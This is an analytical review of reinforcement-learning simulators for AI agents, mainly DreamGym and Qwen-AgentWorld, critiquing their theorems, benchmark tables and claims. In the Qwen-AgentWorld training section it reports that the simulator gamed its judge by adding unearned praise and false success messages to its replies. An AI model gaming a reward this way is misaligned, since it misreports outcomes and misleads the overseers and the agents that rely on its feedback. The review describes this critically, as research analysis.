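(*s*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ₊₁) = *M*(*R*ₜ | *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ, τ)

Here *s* is the text the agent sees, *a* is an action, τ is the task and *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are examples of similar situations. Chen and colleagues call *s* the state, but in the terms used so far it is an observation, because there is no stored record underlying it. The model *M* first writes *R*ₜ, a passage of reasoning about what the action should cause, and then the next text and the reward. The reward is 1 at the last step of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so the same model both generates the pages and scores the attempt.

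The examples come from a replay buffer, which stores transitions, each a record of one action and its result. The buffer starts with real transitions, and DreamGym adds simulated ones during training. At each step, DreamGym retrieves the stored transitions most similar to the current text and action to give the model some facts to work from. Adding simulated transitions keeps the buffer close to what the agent is now doing, but it also means the model can base new results on ones it invented earlier. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, describes a common failure called hallucination drift, in which the agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training data and the simulator's replies move away from anything a real environment would return. A buffer that fills with simulated transitions offers limited protection against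 this.

To train the experience model, Chen and colleagues took recorded attempts and had a stronger language model explain each step. With *R*′ₜ for that explanation and *c*ₜ for the context (the current text, the action, the history and the retrieved examples), the training loss is the average over all recorded transitions of:

−log *P*(*R*′ₜ | *c*ₜ) − log *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *c*ₜ, *R*′ₜ)

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the explanation, and the second is small when it assigns high probability to the recorded next text given that explanation. Neither term includes the reward, so the model presumably learns to write the outcome as part of the final text.

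The explanations take the agent's goal into account. The prompt gives the stronger model the whole attempt and its outcome, and instructs it to judge whether each action was good before describing how the page should change. The experience model learns to do the same. In one example, an agent has to find the message attached to the first commit (a saved change to a program) of April 2023, and it clicks on a counter of total commits. The experience model's reasoning identifies this as the intended click, which should therefore produce a successful state, and the model then generates a list of commits that includes the right month. The simulated website is partly arranged around the task, whereas a real one returns the same page whatever the visitor is looking for. This arrangement probably speeds up learning but gives the agent less practice with unhelpful pages.

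The same example contains a small error. Two commits in the list have the number 1144, whereas on a real page each number would identify a single element. When the agent clicks on 1144, the simulator opens the commit the agent needs.

### New tasks from those the agent sometimes solves

The experience model also writes new tasks by varying existing ones. To choose which tasks to vary, DreamGym looks at the rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ from *n* attempts at each task and computes their variance, where *r̄* is their mean:

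*V* = (1/*n*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²

Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25, so each success contributes 0.75² = 0.5625 and each failure contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. These add up to 1.5, so *V* is 1.5/8, or about 0.19. *V* reaches its maximum of 0.25 with four successes and is zero with none or eight, when GRPO also gets no learning signal. The criterion therefore favours tasks of medium difficulty, and the experience model writes harder versions of them. For example, a request to list living-room furniture by price might become a request to find discounted sofas under $500. A fixed limit on the share of invented tasks keeps the training from moving too far from the original set.

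On a real site, someone would have to check that the shop sells discounted sofas and write a grader for the new task. In DreamGym, the simulator generates the sofas and judges whether the agent succeeded, so adding a task takes almost no work. However, Chen and colleagues treat a mixture of successes and failures as a sign that a task is feasible, when it shows only that the task is feasible in the simulation.

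### The argument that training does not need perfect realism

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can learn without an exact copy of its environment. What it needs, in their view, is interaction that is varied and informative, with results that follow from the agent's actions. Tang and colleagues made a similar case for simulated tool calls. DreamGym comes with a theorem as well, which gives a lower bound on how much an update made in simulation improves the policy in the real environment. If the update changes the policy from π to π′, and *J* is a policy's expected score in the real environment, then:

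*J*(π′) − *J*(π) ≥ *G* − 4γ*B*δ/(1 − γ)³ − 2[ε/(1 − γ) + 2γ*B*η/(1 − γ)²]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *G* is the improvement estimated from simulated attempts;
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one;
- *B* is the largest reward available at one step;
- δ is the furthest the update may move the policy in any situation, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence);
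- ε is the simulator's largest error in a reward;
- η is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof compares each policy's score in the real environment with its score in the simulation. The two scores differ by at most the expression in square brackets, and this difference can reduce the real improvement twice, once for the old policy and once for the new one. The middle term is needed because *G* is estimated from situations the old policy reached, and the new policy may reach different ones.

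The assumptions are strong. ε and η are worst cases over all situations and actions, including ones the agent would rarely meet. The visible text must contain everything that determines what happens next, but much of a real website's state is hidden. The policy must also stay within δ everywhere, but the training algorithms only penalize large changes.

The bound tolerates very little error. If γ = 0.9, *B* = 1 and the simulator's rewards are perfect, the last term is 360η. A score between 0 and 1 cannot improve by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once η passes 1/360, or about 0.3 percent. A tighter version of the same proof, using the fact that an attempt earns at most one reward of 1, would raise this limit to just under 3 percent. For software that always gives the same reply to the same action, η is the highest probability, over all situations, that the simulator writes a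 different reply. Even with the tighter proof, the simulator would have to reproduce the exact list of page elements more than 97 percent of the time in every situation, and a simulated shop that invents its products falls far short of that.

Taken literally, then, the theorem requires an almost exact copy of the shortened page, which fits poorly with the case for imperfect simulators that it is meant to support. Chen and colleagues write that both errors can be very small in practice, but they don't measure either one. Training could still work without a meaningful guarantee, but the case for imperfect simulators has to rest on experiments.

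### Results on three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues used three real sandboxes. WebShop is an imitation shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent searches for an item that fits a description and buys it. ALFWorld sets household tasks in text, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. WebArena consists of working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. Chen and colleagues trained the agents on 647 of WebArena's tasks and tested them on the other 165, a subset called WebArena-Lite.

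Each agent trained with GRPO or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. The "real" agents learned from 80,000 transitions in the real environment, the "simulated" agents trained only in simulation, and the "both" agents trained in simulation and then on 5,000 real transitions. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each agent completed in the real environment.

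| Benchmark and agent | GRPO, real | GRPO, simulated | GRPO, both | PPO, real | PPO, simulated | PPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
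| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

On WebShop, agents trained in simulation scored within about three points of agents trained in the real environment in five of six comparisons, and six points lower in the other. On ALFWorld, they scored lower in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average and by more than eight for Qwen, though Chen and colleagues describe these results as on par too. In three of the six, the agents trained in simulation also scored below an agent trained only to imitate 20,000 recorded real transitions.

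The larger gap on ALFWorld is surprising, because ALFWorld seems easier to simulate than WebShop. *From Word to World* (2025) describes text simulators built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Plans that agents made in those simulators succeeded on average 98 percent as often as the agents did in the real ALFWorld, but only 76 percent as often on WebShop. The gap may be smaller on WebShop partly because an agent there mostly has to learn a routine of searching and comparing, which it can practise on invented products, much as ZeroSearch's agents practised on invented documents.

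On WebArena-Lite, agents trained in simulation beat agents trained on the real sites in every comparison. They completed about 12 percent of the tasks on average, or 19 out of 165, against about 6 percent for the agents trained on the real sites. But the real sites were a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues could run only four servers, and so only four attempts at a time, and they had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. Some attempts failed to execute, and WebArena's own grader marked some wrongly. The result shows that a simulator can beat a small, unreliable installation of the real software, but it is little evidence about how a simulator would compare with a well-run one. Chen and colleagues call DreamGym the only viable way to train agents on WebArena by reinforcement learning. Yet they cite an earlier system, WebAgent-R1, which *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues,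 2026) describes as training web agents by reinforcement learning over whole tasks.

The results section of the DreamGym paper gives WebArena success rates above 30 percent for agents trained purely in simulation, with all three base models, but the table it cites gives 9.1 to 14.5 percent. The version published at ICLR contains the same sentence and table. The results section probably presents a relative improvement as a success rate. The abstract puts DreamGym more than 30 percent ahead of every alternative, which is correct in relative terms, since the smallest gain in the table, from 7.3 to 10.0 percent, is an increase of 37 percent. The table is more reliable because a separate experiment on the system's parts gives a similar figure, 13.3 percent, for the full system.

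### The real data behind the zero

The agents trained in simulation used no real transitions, but Chen and colleagues trained the experience model, which simulates the environment, on recorded real attempts: 3,600 for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps per attempt, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions for each environment, around half as many as the agents trained in the real environments used. Li, Wang and colleagues list DreamGym among the methods that need no real environment, which is true only of the agent's own training.

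Much of this data already existed. For WebShop, 1,600 of the attempts were human demonstrations that the benchmark's makers had published. For WebArena, Chen and colleagues took successful attempts by the best agents on the public leaderboard. In each environment, they added attempts by a strong agent and some random actions, so that the simulator's training data would also include the results of an agent's mistakes. A developer who wanted to simulate a private system would have to collect all of this data first.

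The experience model can be trained on less data. Chen and colleagues varied its training set from 2,000 to 40,000 transitions. With only 10,000, a simulator built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced WebShop agents with a success rate above 50 percent. A 3-billion-parameter simulator reached about 55 percent with 20,000. Agents that imitated 20,000 real transitions directly scored 32 to 35 percent. On WebShop, the same amount of recorded experience was much more useful for training a simulator than as examples for the agent to imitate, although the simulator also benefited from the stronger model's explanations. *From Word to World* found that accurate prediction requires much more data, with accuracy levelling off at around 20,000 whole attempts on ALFWorld and 70,000 on WebShop. DreamGym's agents learned from simulators trained on far less, which supports the argument against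 perfect realism better than the theorem does.

### Finishing in the real environment

An agent can also do most of its training in DreamGym and then finish with ordinary reinforcement learning on real software. This hybrid used 5,000 real transitions, about 6 percent as many as the agents trained only on real software used. Its largest lead over those agents came with Llama-3.1-8B and GRPO on WebShop, where it scored 75.0 percent, compared with 65.0 for real training alone and 63.9 for simulation alone.

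The short real phase added about seven points on average on both WebShop and ALFWorld, as one would expect if simulation teaches the general routine but leaves errors that training on the real software can correct. It added almost nothing on WebArena-Lite, perhaps because the real phase there suffered from the same poor installation as the real baseline.

On WebShop and ALFWorld, the hybrid beat training in the real environment in nine of twelve cases and fell slightly behind in the other three, though Chen and colleagues write that it won consistently. They also report an improvement of more than 40 percent from less than a tenth of the real data. Only the WebArena-Lite results support the 40 percent figure, since the largest relative gain elsewhere is about 15 percent. The data figure leaves out what was used to train the simulator. With that included, the hybrid on WebShop used about 41,000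 real transitions, half as many as the agents trained in the real environment. For a developer, the saving may still be close to what they report, because old recordings cost little and live attempts are slow. The table has no agent trained on 5,000 real transitions alone, so it is unclear how much of the final score depended on the simulated phase.

GTM's document-retrieval agent followed the same order but did most of its training with the real tool. DynaWeb uses real experience throughout training, randomly mixing recorded expert attempts with attempts in a simulated web, so it needs no live website. However, recordings cannot show an agent the consequences of its own mistakes. If an agent has wrongly learned from the simulator that a button works, recordings of an expert who never presses it will not correct the error, but a later phase of training in the real environment probably will.

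An agent can also warm up without a separate simulator. In another experiment in *From Word to World*, the agent's own model first learned to predict the environment's replies, then imitated successful attempts, and finally trained by reinforcement learning. Agents with this warm-up performed better by the end of training than agents without it on ALFWorld and on SciWorld, a set of text-based science tasks.

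### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues removed the main parts of DreamGym one at a time and trained new agents.

| Version of DreamGym | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.9 | 13.3 |
| Without the replay buffer | 59.2 | 9.7 |
| Without reasoning before each reply | 55.8 | 7.3 |
| Without new tasks | 57.3 | 7.3 |

Every part helped, but the new tasks matter most for interpreting the main results. The full system's scores match those of Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop and Llama-3.2-3B on WebArena-Lite, both trained with GRPO. When trained on the real sites with only the original tasks, those models scored 65.0 and 7.3. Simulated training with only the original tasks scored nearly eight points lower on WebShop and the same on WebArena-Lite. The simulated pages were therefore somewhat worse to learn from than real ones, and suitable new tasks made up the difference.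 This is still an advantage of simulation, because new tasks are easy to add only when a simulator can play them out. But a developer who could generate and grade new tasks on the real software might well do better than either approach.

Removing reasoning caused the largest drop on WebShop. To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o score 100 attempts for consistency, variety, informativeness and freedom from hallucination. Without reasoning, the simulated pages became less informative and contained more errors. The pages stopped following from one another when the history of the attempt was removed.

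These scores measure how plausible a page is, not how faithful it is to the real site. GPT-4o saw the page before the action, the action and the predicted result, but never the page that the real site would have returned. The comparison included the real environment, and DreamGym still scored best or nearly best on all four criteria. Since simulated pages can match real ones for freedom from hallucination on this scale, the scores cannot show how far the simulated pages differ from the real site.

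On WebArena, training in simulation also took only between a third and a fifth as long as training on the real sites, counting both the collection of attempts and the use of AI chips. The four-server limit must account for part of this difference. On WebShop, where the real environment ran properly, success rates in simulated training rose faster over the first 40 training steps and fluctuated less than in real training.

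### Skills that carried over between websites but not to household tasks

Chen and colleagues also trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in another. An agent trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than agents that had imitated recordings of WebArena, and an agent trained on simulated WebArena tasks did better on WebShop than agents that had imitated recordings of WebShop. The imitating agents were easy to beat on WebArena, where they completed only 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the tasks, or 9 to 12 out of 165. But they completed 32 to 35 percent on WebShop, so some general skill at using websites does seem to carry over.

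It did not carry over to ALFWorld, where agents trained on either set of web tasks performed much worse. Both web environments present a page as a list of elements to click or fill in, while ALFWorld describes a room and expects commands such as opening a cupboard. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of their shortened text format, but they did not test an agent trained on real websites, which might fail in the same way. Each experience model also covered only one environment. In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose a single model that would simulate many environments, so that an agent could prepare for software it had never used.

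## Qwen-AgentWorld: one model that simulates seven kinds of computer environment

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents the broader kind of simulator that DreamGym's makers had proposed. A single language model can respond to an agent's actions as a tool server, a search engine, a command-line terminal, a software project, an Android phone, a website or a desktop computer would. No earlier text simulator covered as many kinds of environment. The model comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Agents trained with it improved on real tasks, but mainly when the designers had specified in detail what the simulated environment contained and how it should behave.

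### WebWorld, the forerunner

Four months earlier, some of the same researchers had built a simulator for the open web alone. Most web simulators until then, including DreamGym, had been trained on a few benchmark sites. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) took web addresses from the large text collections that developers use for pre-training and recorded what happened on the live sites. Simple programs clicked at random (293,000 trajectories), language-model agents explored with goals they set themselves (38,000), and other agents carried out specified tasks (94,000). These 425,000 trajectories are part of a training set of 1.06 million, which also includes recordings converted into other page formats, published agent logs and general conversation.

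Xiao and colleagues then had an agent attempt tasks inside WebWorld and fine-tuned ordinary Qwen models to imitate 8,000 of the successful trajectories, without reinforcement learning. They tested the models on WebArena, the set of working website copies that DreamGym also used. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 9.8 to 20.7 percent, and a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 15.1 to 24.3 percent, not far below GPT-4o's 26.6 percent.

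These gains are large, but Xiao and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same number of real trajectories, so it is unclear how training on simulated browsing compares with training on real browsing. They also acknowledge that WebWorld tends to generate the agent's intended outcome too readily. Because the method keeps only successful attempts, it may keep some that would have failed on a real site.

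### Seven environments in one text format

Qwen-AgentWorld extends the approach from web pages to most of the software that agents use. For phones, websites and desktops, it describes the screen as a structured list of elements, much like the one a screen reader uses, and it never produces images.

| Environment | What the agent sends | What the simulator returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers | A structured tool call | The tool's response, such as a file or database records |
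| Search | A query, or a request for a page's text | Search results or the page's text |
| Terminal | Commands and keystrokes | The terminal's output |
| Software projects | Commands to read, edit or run code | File contents, changes and program output |
| Android | Taps, swipes and typing | The elements on the next screen |
| Web | Clicks, typing and navigation | The elements on the next page |
| Desktop | Mouse and keyboard actions | The elements in the open windows |

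In the notation used earlier, the simulator replaces the environment *E* with a model *f* that also reads a prompt *c*:

*o*ₜ₊₁ ~ *f*( · | *c*, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The prompt has up to five parts:

- a task description, which tells the model what to simulate and how closely to follow real behaviour;
- an action space, which lists the available tools or commands and their formats;
- an initial state, such as the installed programs, the files or the contents of a database;
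- demonstrations, which are a few sample actions with their results;
- a simulation instruction, which sets special conditions for this attempt.

The simulation instruction is the unusual part. In one terminal example, the initial state describes a Linux machine with 41 gigabytes of free disk space, and the instruction reduces this to 2. If the agent installs a large machine-learning library, the download should finish and the unpacking should then fail for lack of space. The output of later commands has to be consistent with this, so a disk report must show a full disk and the downloaded file must still be there. An engineer could set up the same fault on a real machine, but would have to set up each kind of fault separately, whereas the simulation instruction takes only a few sentences to write.

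For search, the simulator's instruction contains the question, the correct answer and a rule against revealing the answer. ZeroSearch also gave its simulator the answer, but without such a rule.

### Where the 10 million trajectories came from

Zuo and colleagues trained the simulator on more than 10 million real-environment trajectories from three sources. The main source was a set of machines that the team ran continuously. It included containers for running code and tools, tool servers, terminals that kept their state between commands, and Android, browser and desktop systems. Software generated tasks for these machines, and agents carried them out.

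The second source was public material, such as recordings of terminal sessions, logs of agents' tool calls and traces of programs running in code repositories. This material contains unusual commands and rare errors that generated tasks would probably miss. It is also messy, so a group of agents cleaned, divided and scored it. The third source was the agent trajectories that the Qwen team had accumulated while developing its general models.

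Building the simulator therefore required a large number of containers, phones and browsers, although agents can now train in it without them. Others can use the 35-billion-parameter version without repeating that work, because Qwen has published its weights, along with prompt templates for all seven environments.

### Three stages of training

The first stage uses nearly all of the data and continues the model's ordinary pre-training, now on recorded interactions. The model reads the history and latest action and learns to predict the environment's response. Zuo and colleagues added texts on law, medicine, finance, computer security and industrial control, because a model can hardly simulate a hospital's record system without some knowledge of medicine.

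Many recorded replies teach almost nothing because the tool just repeats the request. To find them, Zuo and colleagues compare the set of words in the action, *A*, with the set in the reply, *O*:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *O*| / |*A*|,  novelty = |*O* \ *A*| / |*O*|

Suppose the agent sends "note buy milk today" and the tool returns "note buy milk today saved". All four words the agent sent appear in the reply, so the overlap is 100 percent. Only one of the reply's five words is new, so the novelty is 20 percent. For replies like this, training counts only 5 percent of the text. It counts a file's contents in full because they are almost entirely new. The repetitive replies stay in the history, since later steps may depend on them.

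The second stage teaches the model to reason before it predicts. A general reasoning model wrote three candidate predictions for each of 10,250 examples, and a judge picked the best. Zuo and colleagues discarded examples where even the best prediction was too weak, which left 7,094.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on 92,308 trajectories, with one prediction taken from each. The simulator is the policy, and its action is the predicted reply. A judge compares that reply with the real one and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The reward is the sum of the five scores, up to 25. Some examples also have a program that checks the reply and gives a reward of 0 or 25. The training combines the judge's reward and the program's in a ratio of nine to one.

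Zuo and colleagues added the program checks partly because the simulator learned to exploit the judge. It began adding praise to its replies, such as saying that an operation had succeeded with every field correctly filled in, and the judge scored these replies higher. An agent trained against such a simulator would keep reading that its actions had worked when they had not. In response, they also made the judging stricter, requiring an exact match wherever the real reply is predictable.

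Qwen-AgentWorld also reports an attempt to reward the simulator for replies that a judge could not tell from real ones. This barely worked, because the judge had to pick one reply as real even when the real and simulated replies were almost identical, which made the reward close to random.

On the team's own test of how well models predict an environment's replies, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. This score matters less than what agents learn from the model.

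### An agent trained on 4,000 simulated OpenClaw environments

OpenClaw is an open-source platform on which agents do everyday digital work, such as sorting email, scheduling, managing files and using a browser. Zuo and colleagues used it to test whether the simulator could handle an environment it had not learned from.

Zuo and colleagues started with a small number of real OpenClaw trajectories. From each, they extracted the user's request and the relevant initial state, including installed applications, account settings and files. They then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments and wrote a list of criteria for grading each task. The agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had up to 50 turns per attempt. They trained one copy of it with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator and another with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model. They tested both copies on two sets of OpenClaw tasks.

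| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained against Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained against Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The ordinary model was almost useless as a simulator here, although ordinary models had worked well enough in ZeroSearch and TRUSTEE. One likely reason is that the agents in those experiments were much weaker and still had to learn the basic routine of searching or calling tools, which an agent can learn in almost any plausible environment. An agent that already scores 65.4 has learned that routine. Its remaining mistakes probably depend on how files, accounts and applications behave, which is hard to learn from an inaccurate simulator.

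Zuo and colleagues credit the difference to their special training. A cleaner test would have used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the general model of the same size and design that they treat as Qwen-AgentWorld's starting point. Even without the special training, that model predicted replies better than Qwen3.6-Plus, so some of the gap between the two agents may come from choosing a weak model for comparison. They also did not train an agent on real OpenClaw installations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement possible with real training the simulation achieved.

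### Tool servers: plain simulation failed and detailed instructions helped

The next experiment shows more directly what a simulator needs. The agent was an internal version of the same 35-billion-parameter model. The tests were Tool Decathlon, which has long tasks across 32 applications, and MCPMark, which has 127 tasks on tool servers. Both benchmarks check results by running real software.

To build the training environments, Zuo and colleagues had strong agents, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, attempt tasks on real tool servers. They kept only the attempts that passed an automatic check and turned each one into a prompt for the simulator. The prompt included the tools, the server's settings and a summary of facts that the agent could not see directly, such as the contents of a database and who had permission to change it. It also included control instructions for the simulator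 on how to respond at each turn, which errors to introduce, which results to hold back and what the final state should be if the agent succeeded. The plain version of the simulation left out these instructions.

| Agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| After plain simulation | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| After simulation with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

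Zuo and colleagues conclude that simulated training in this domain does not work at all without control instructions. The direction of the results supports this conclusion, but the number of tasks is small. The Tool Decathlon scores are consistent with the three agents completing 35, 34 and 39 of 108 tasks. On MCPMark, the scores for each server type are consistent with 29, 33 and 43 completed tasks, though these counts would make the first two averages slightly higher than those reported. If the counts are right, the agent trained with control instructions completed 82 tasks across both tests, compared with 67 for the agent trained without them. If the tasks are treated as independent draws, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

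The gains were also uneven. With control instructions, the agent improved on files (16.7 to 30.0 percent), Postgres databases (28.6 to 47.6 percent) and the note-taking program Notion (25.0 to 42.9 percent). It did not improve on GitHub or on one group of browser tasks, where every version of the agent scored zero.

The control instructions both gave the simulator facts about what should happen, which made its replies more accurate, and added obstacles, which made the tasks more demanding. Zuo and colleagues blame the failure of plain simulation on replies with too little factual basis, which suggests that the facts mattered more. An experiment with the facts but without the obstacles would have settled whether they did.

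A simulator with access to the required final state may also reveal it to the agent. Zuo and colleagues reply that their agents did better on new tasks with real software, where no such hints exist. The higher scores therefore can't have come from leaks, although leaks could still have made some of the training useless.

### Search agents trained in invented worlds

A simulated search engine poses problems that a simulated file server does not when a task involves real events. The agent may already have learned the answer and skip the search. If it does search, the simulator may generate a false but believable claim, which the agent may later treat as true. ZeroSearch's simulator, for example, named the wrong winner of the 2018 Tour de France.

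Zuo and colleagues avoid both problems by inventing the world as well. For instance, a scenario might be set in 2030, after 430 people have moved to Mars, and the simulator then writes population records, news stories and search results to match. Because these settlers do not exist, the agent cannot answer questions about them from memory and has to search, and nothing it reads about them can replace a true belief. Some of the invented worlds still overlap with the real one, however. One ranks the smartphones of 2029, with real brands and made-up models.

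Each of the 1,000 worlds is built around a database of 300 to 500 rows. A group of language models collects real documents on a subject, designs tables based on them and fills the tables with invented entries. A program then queries the database to compute an answer, and a language model writes a question to fit it. The correct answers therefore come from an actual database, even though a language model writes everything the agent reads. Automatic checks confirm that the facts look realistic but cannot be found on the real web. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which Zuo and colleagues cite as sharing their idea, stays closer to reality. It describes an isolated virtual web, built to mirror the structure of the live one, with its own search and browsing tools.

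The simulator also had instructions to make searching harder. The snippet under each link could hint at the answer but not state it in full, and each page of results mixed relevant links with less relevant ones. The agent had to open pages, rephrase its queries and combine several sources.

Zuo and colleagues tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent gathers information from the real web and arranges it in a table. The main score, F1, is calculated like ZeroSearch's reward, but with table cells instead of words. If the full table has 100 cells and an agent fills in 80, 40 of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 40 / (80 + 100), or about 44 percent. A stricter version counts whole rows instead of cells.

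| Agent | F1 by cell, before | F1 by cell, after | F1 by row, before | F1 by row, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 34.02 | 50.31 | 13.72 | 24.21 |
| 397 billion parameters | 70.11 | 73.98 | 45.69 | 51.74 |

The smaller agent improved far more, which would make sense if it had more of the basic routine left to learn. The larger agent also improved, but it was at least as large as any version of Qwen-AgentWorld, so its gain did not come simply from practising against a bigger model. It seems to have learned from the design of the worlds and from their reliable answers. The invented facts in those worlds did not prevent this, because the skill that carried over to the real web was a way of searching.

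### The comparison with a live search engine

Zuo and colleagues also trained the 35-billion-parameter agent with a live search engine and compared the two methods over the first 60 training steps. Within those steps, the agent trained in invented worlds reached an F1 by cell of 50.3, while the one trained with the live engine reached 45.6. The researchers present this as a case of simulated training surpassing real training.

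However, the two agents' training differed in more than the source of their search results. Only the simulated engine had instructions to withhold information. The questions must have differed too, because a live search engine cannot answer questions about an invented world.

Withholding information made the agent trained in simulation open more pages. It went from 2.5 pages per attempt to 4, because opening pages was the only way to get the answer. The agent trained with the live engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because live snippets often contained enough to answer the question. Both agents also learned to search more precisely, going from about five searches per attempt to about three and a half.

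WideSearch tasks require complete tables, which makes opening pages especially useful. The higher score may therefore come largely from the habit of opening pages, which the designers set out to teach. They could have taught it with the live search engine too, by adding a short program that cut down the snippets before the agent saw them. Training an agent that way, or in a simulation with ordinary snippets, would show whether the simulation itself contributed anything, but the paper reports neither experiment.

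Sixty steps is also a short run. GTM's document-retrieval agent looked successful after 40 steps of simulated training and then collapsed, and the live-engine agent here might have caught up with more training. The comparison is still useful to developers because it shows that, in a short run, a simulated search engine with deliberate obstacles can train an agent at least as well as an unmodified real one, without sending any queries to the web.

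### Control and coverage, not cost

Zuo and colleagues defend simulation as a way to train on situations that real environments rarely or never offer. They explicitly do not present it as a way to save money or time, as most earlier work did. In its launch post, Alibaba still calls real interaction the gold standard for making agents reliable, according to a Chinese press report, 智东西's *开源！阿里甩出首个语言世界模型，能造智能体环境* (2026).

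Saving money is a weak reason to use a simulator like Qwen-AgentWorld. ZeroSearch replaced paid queries with a small model that wrote a few short documents, whereas Qwen-AgentWorld reasons at length before each reply. In 129 replies that Zuo and colleagues examined, the model rechecked a prediction about ten times per reply on average, and 56 times in one case. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most requests. Zuo and colleagues give no cost figures, but a real terminal lists the files in a folder almost instantly on an ordinary processor, so simulating one probably costs more than running it.

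A better argument for simulators is coverage, since they can at least approximate systems that have no copy to train on. A system may have no copy because it belongs to a company, because its actions cannot be undone, or because nobody has published a working version. But nobody can check the approximation without access to the real system. The OpenClaw experiment is encouraging because the environment was new to the simulator. However, OpenClaw is open software for familiar office tasks, and the team had real trajectories to start from, so it was a much easier test than a hospital's private record system would be.

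The argument from control has the strongest experimental support. A designer can tell the simulator to produce occasional server errors, return results one page at a time, or make some operations in a batch fail, and can choose these conditions to target the agent's weaknesses. But this works only if the simulator follows instructions, and Qwen-AgentWorld is not the best model at that. Zuo and colleagues used programs to check whether simulators followed special instructions, reproduced errors and stayed consistent over long histories. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored 67.1 percent on these three abilities combined, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 70.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It ranks fourth in the paper's table, although the paper's text describes it as second.

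Qwen-AgentWorld scored 59.0 on search, where the experiments relied most on control. The general Qwen model of the same size scored 63.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.6. Training a model to predict what real environments return may make it somewhat worse at departing from them when asked. A strong general model might therefore be better for simulating invented worlds, but Zuo and colleagues did not train an agent with one as the simulator under the same instructions.

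### Why the initial state proved decisive

Zuo and colleagues call state the bottleneck of simulated training, meaning that agents gain little unless the simulator starts with a detailed description of what the environment contains. For example, suppose an agent asks a simulated Notion workspace for all equipment whose loan has expired. The simulator can work out the answer if its prompt lists the equipment. Otherwise it has to make up items, and it may make up different ones when the agent rephrases the request. An agent that checks its work would then find contradictions it did not cause, and training might teach it that checking is pointless.

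This conclusion fits all three experiments. The OpenClaw environments had files and account settings, the successful tool-server environments had detailed instructions on what each call should return, and the invented worlds had a database. But no experiment varied only the amount of detail in the initial state, so the paper supports the conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of that detail.

Better evidence comes from outside the Qwen team. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Simia, tested the published 35-billion-parameter simulator as a planning aid. An agent tried a task up to 16 times in simulation, a model chose the most promising attempt, and the score was how often the chosen attempt succeeded in the real environment. The tests covered airline and shop service, everyday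 apps and office work.

Qwen-AgentWorld outperformed the general model it was built on in all 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. On the shop's tasks, for example, it scored 36.8 percent with a single attempt, and the general model scored 7.0. But the general model scored 63.2 on those tasks when Li and colleagues let it look things up in the real environment before each prediction, without changing anything there. Across all the tests, the general model with this access beat Qwen-AgentWorld by 12.4 points on average, so seeing the actual records helped more than training on millions of trajectories from other systems.

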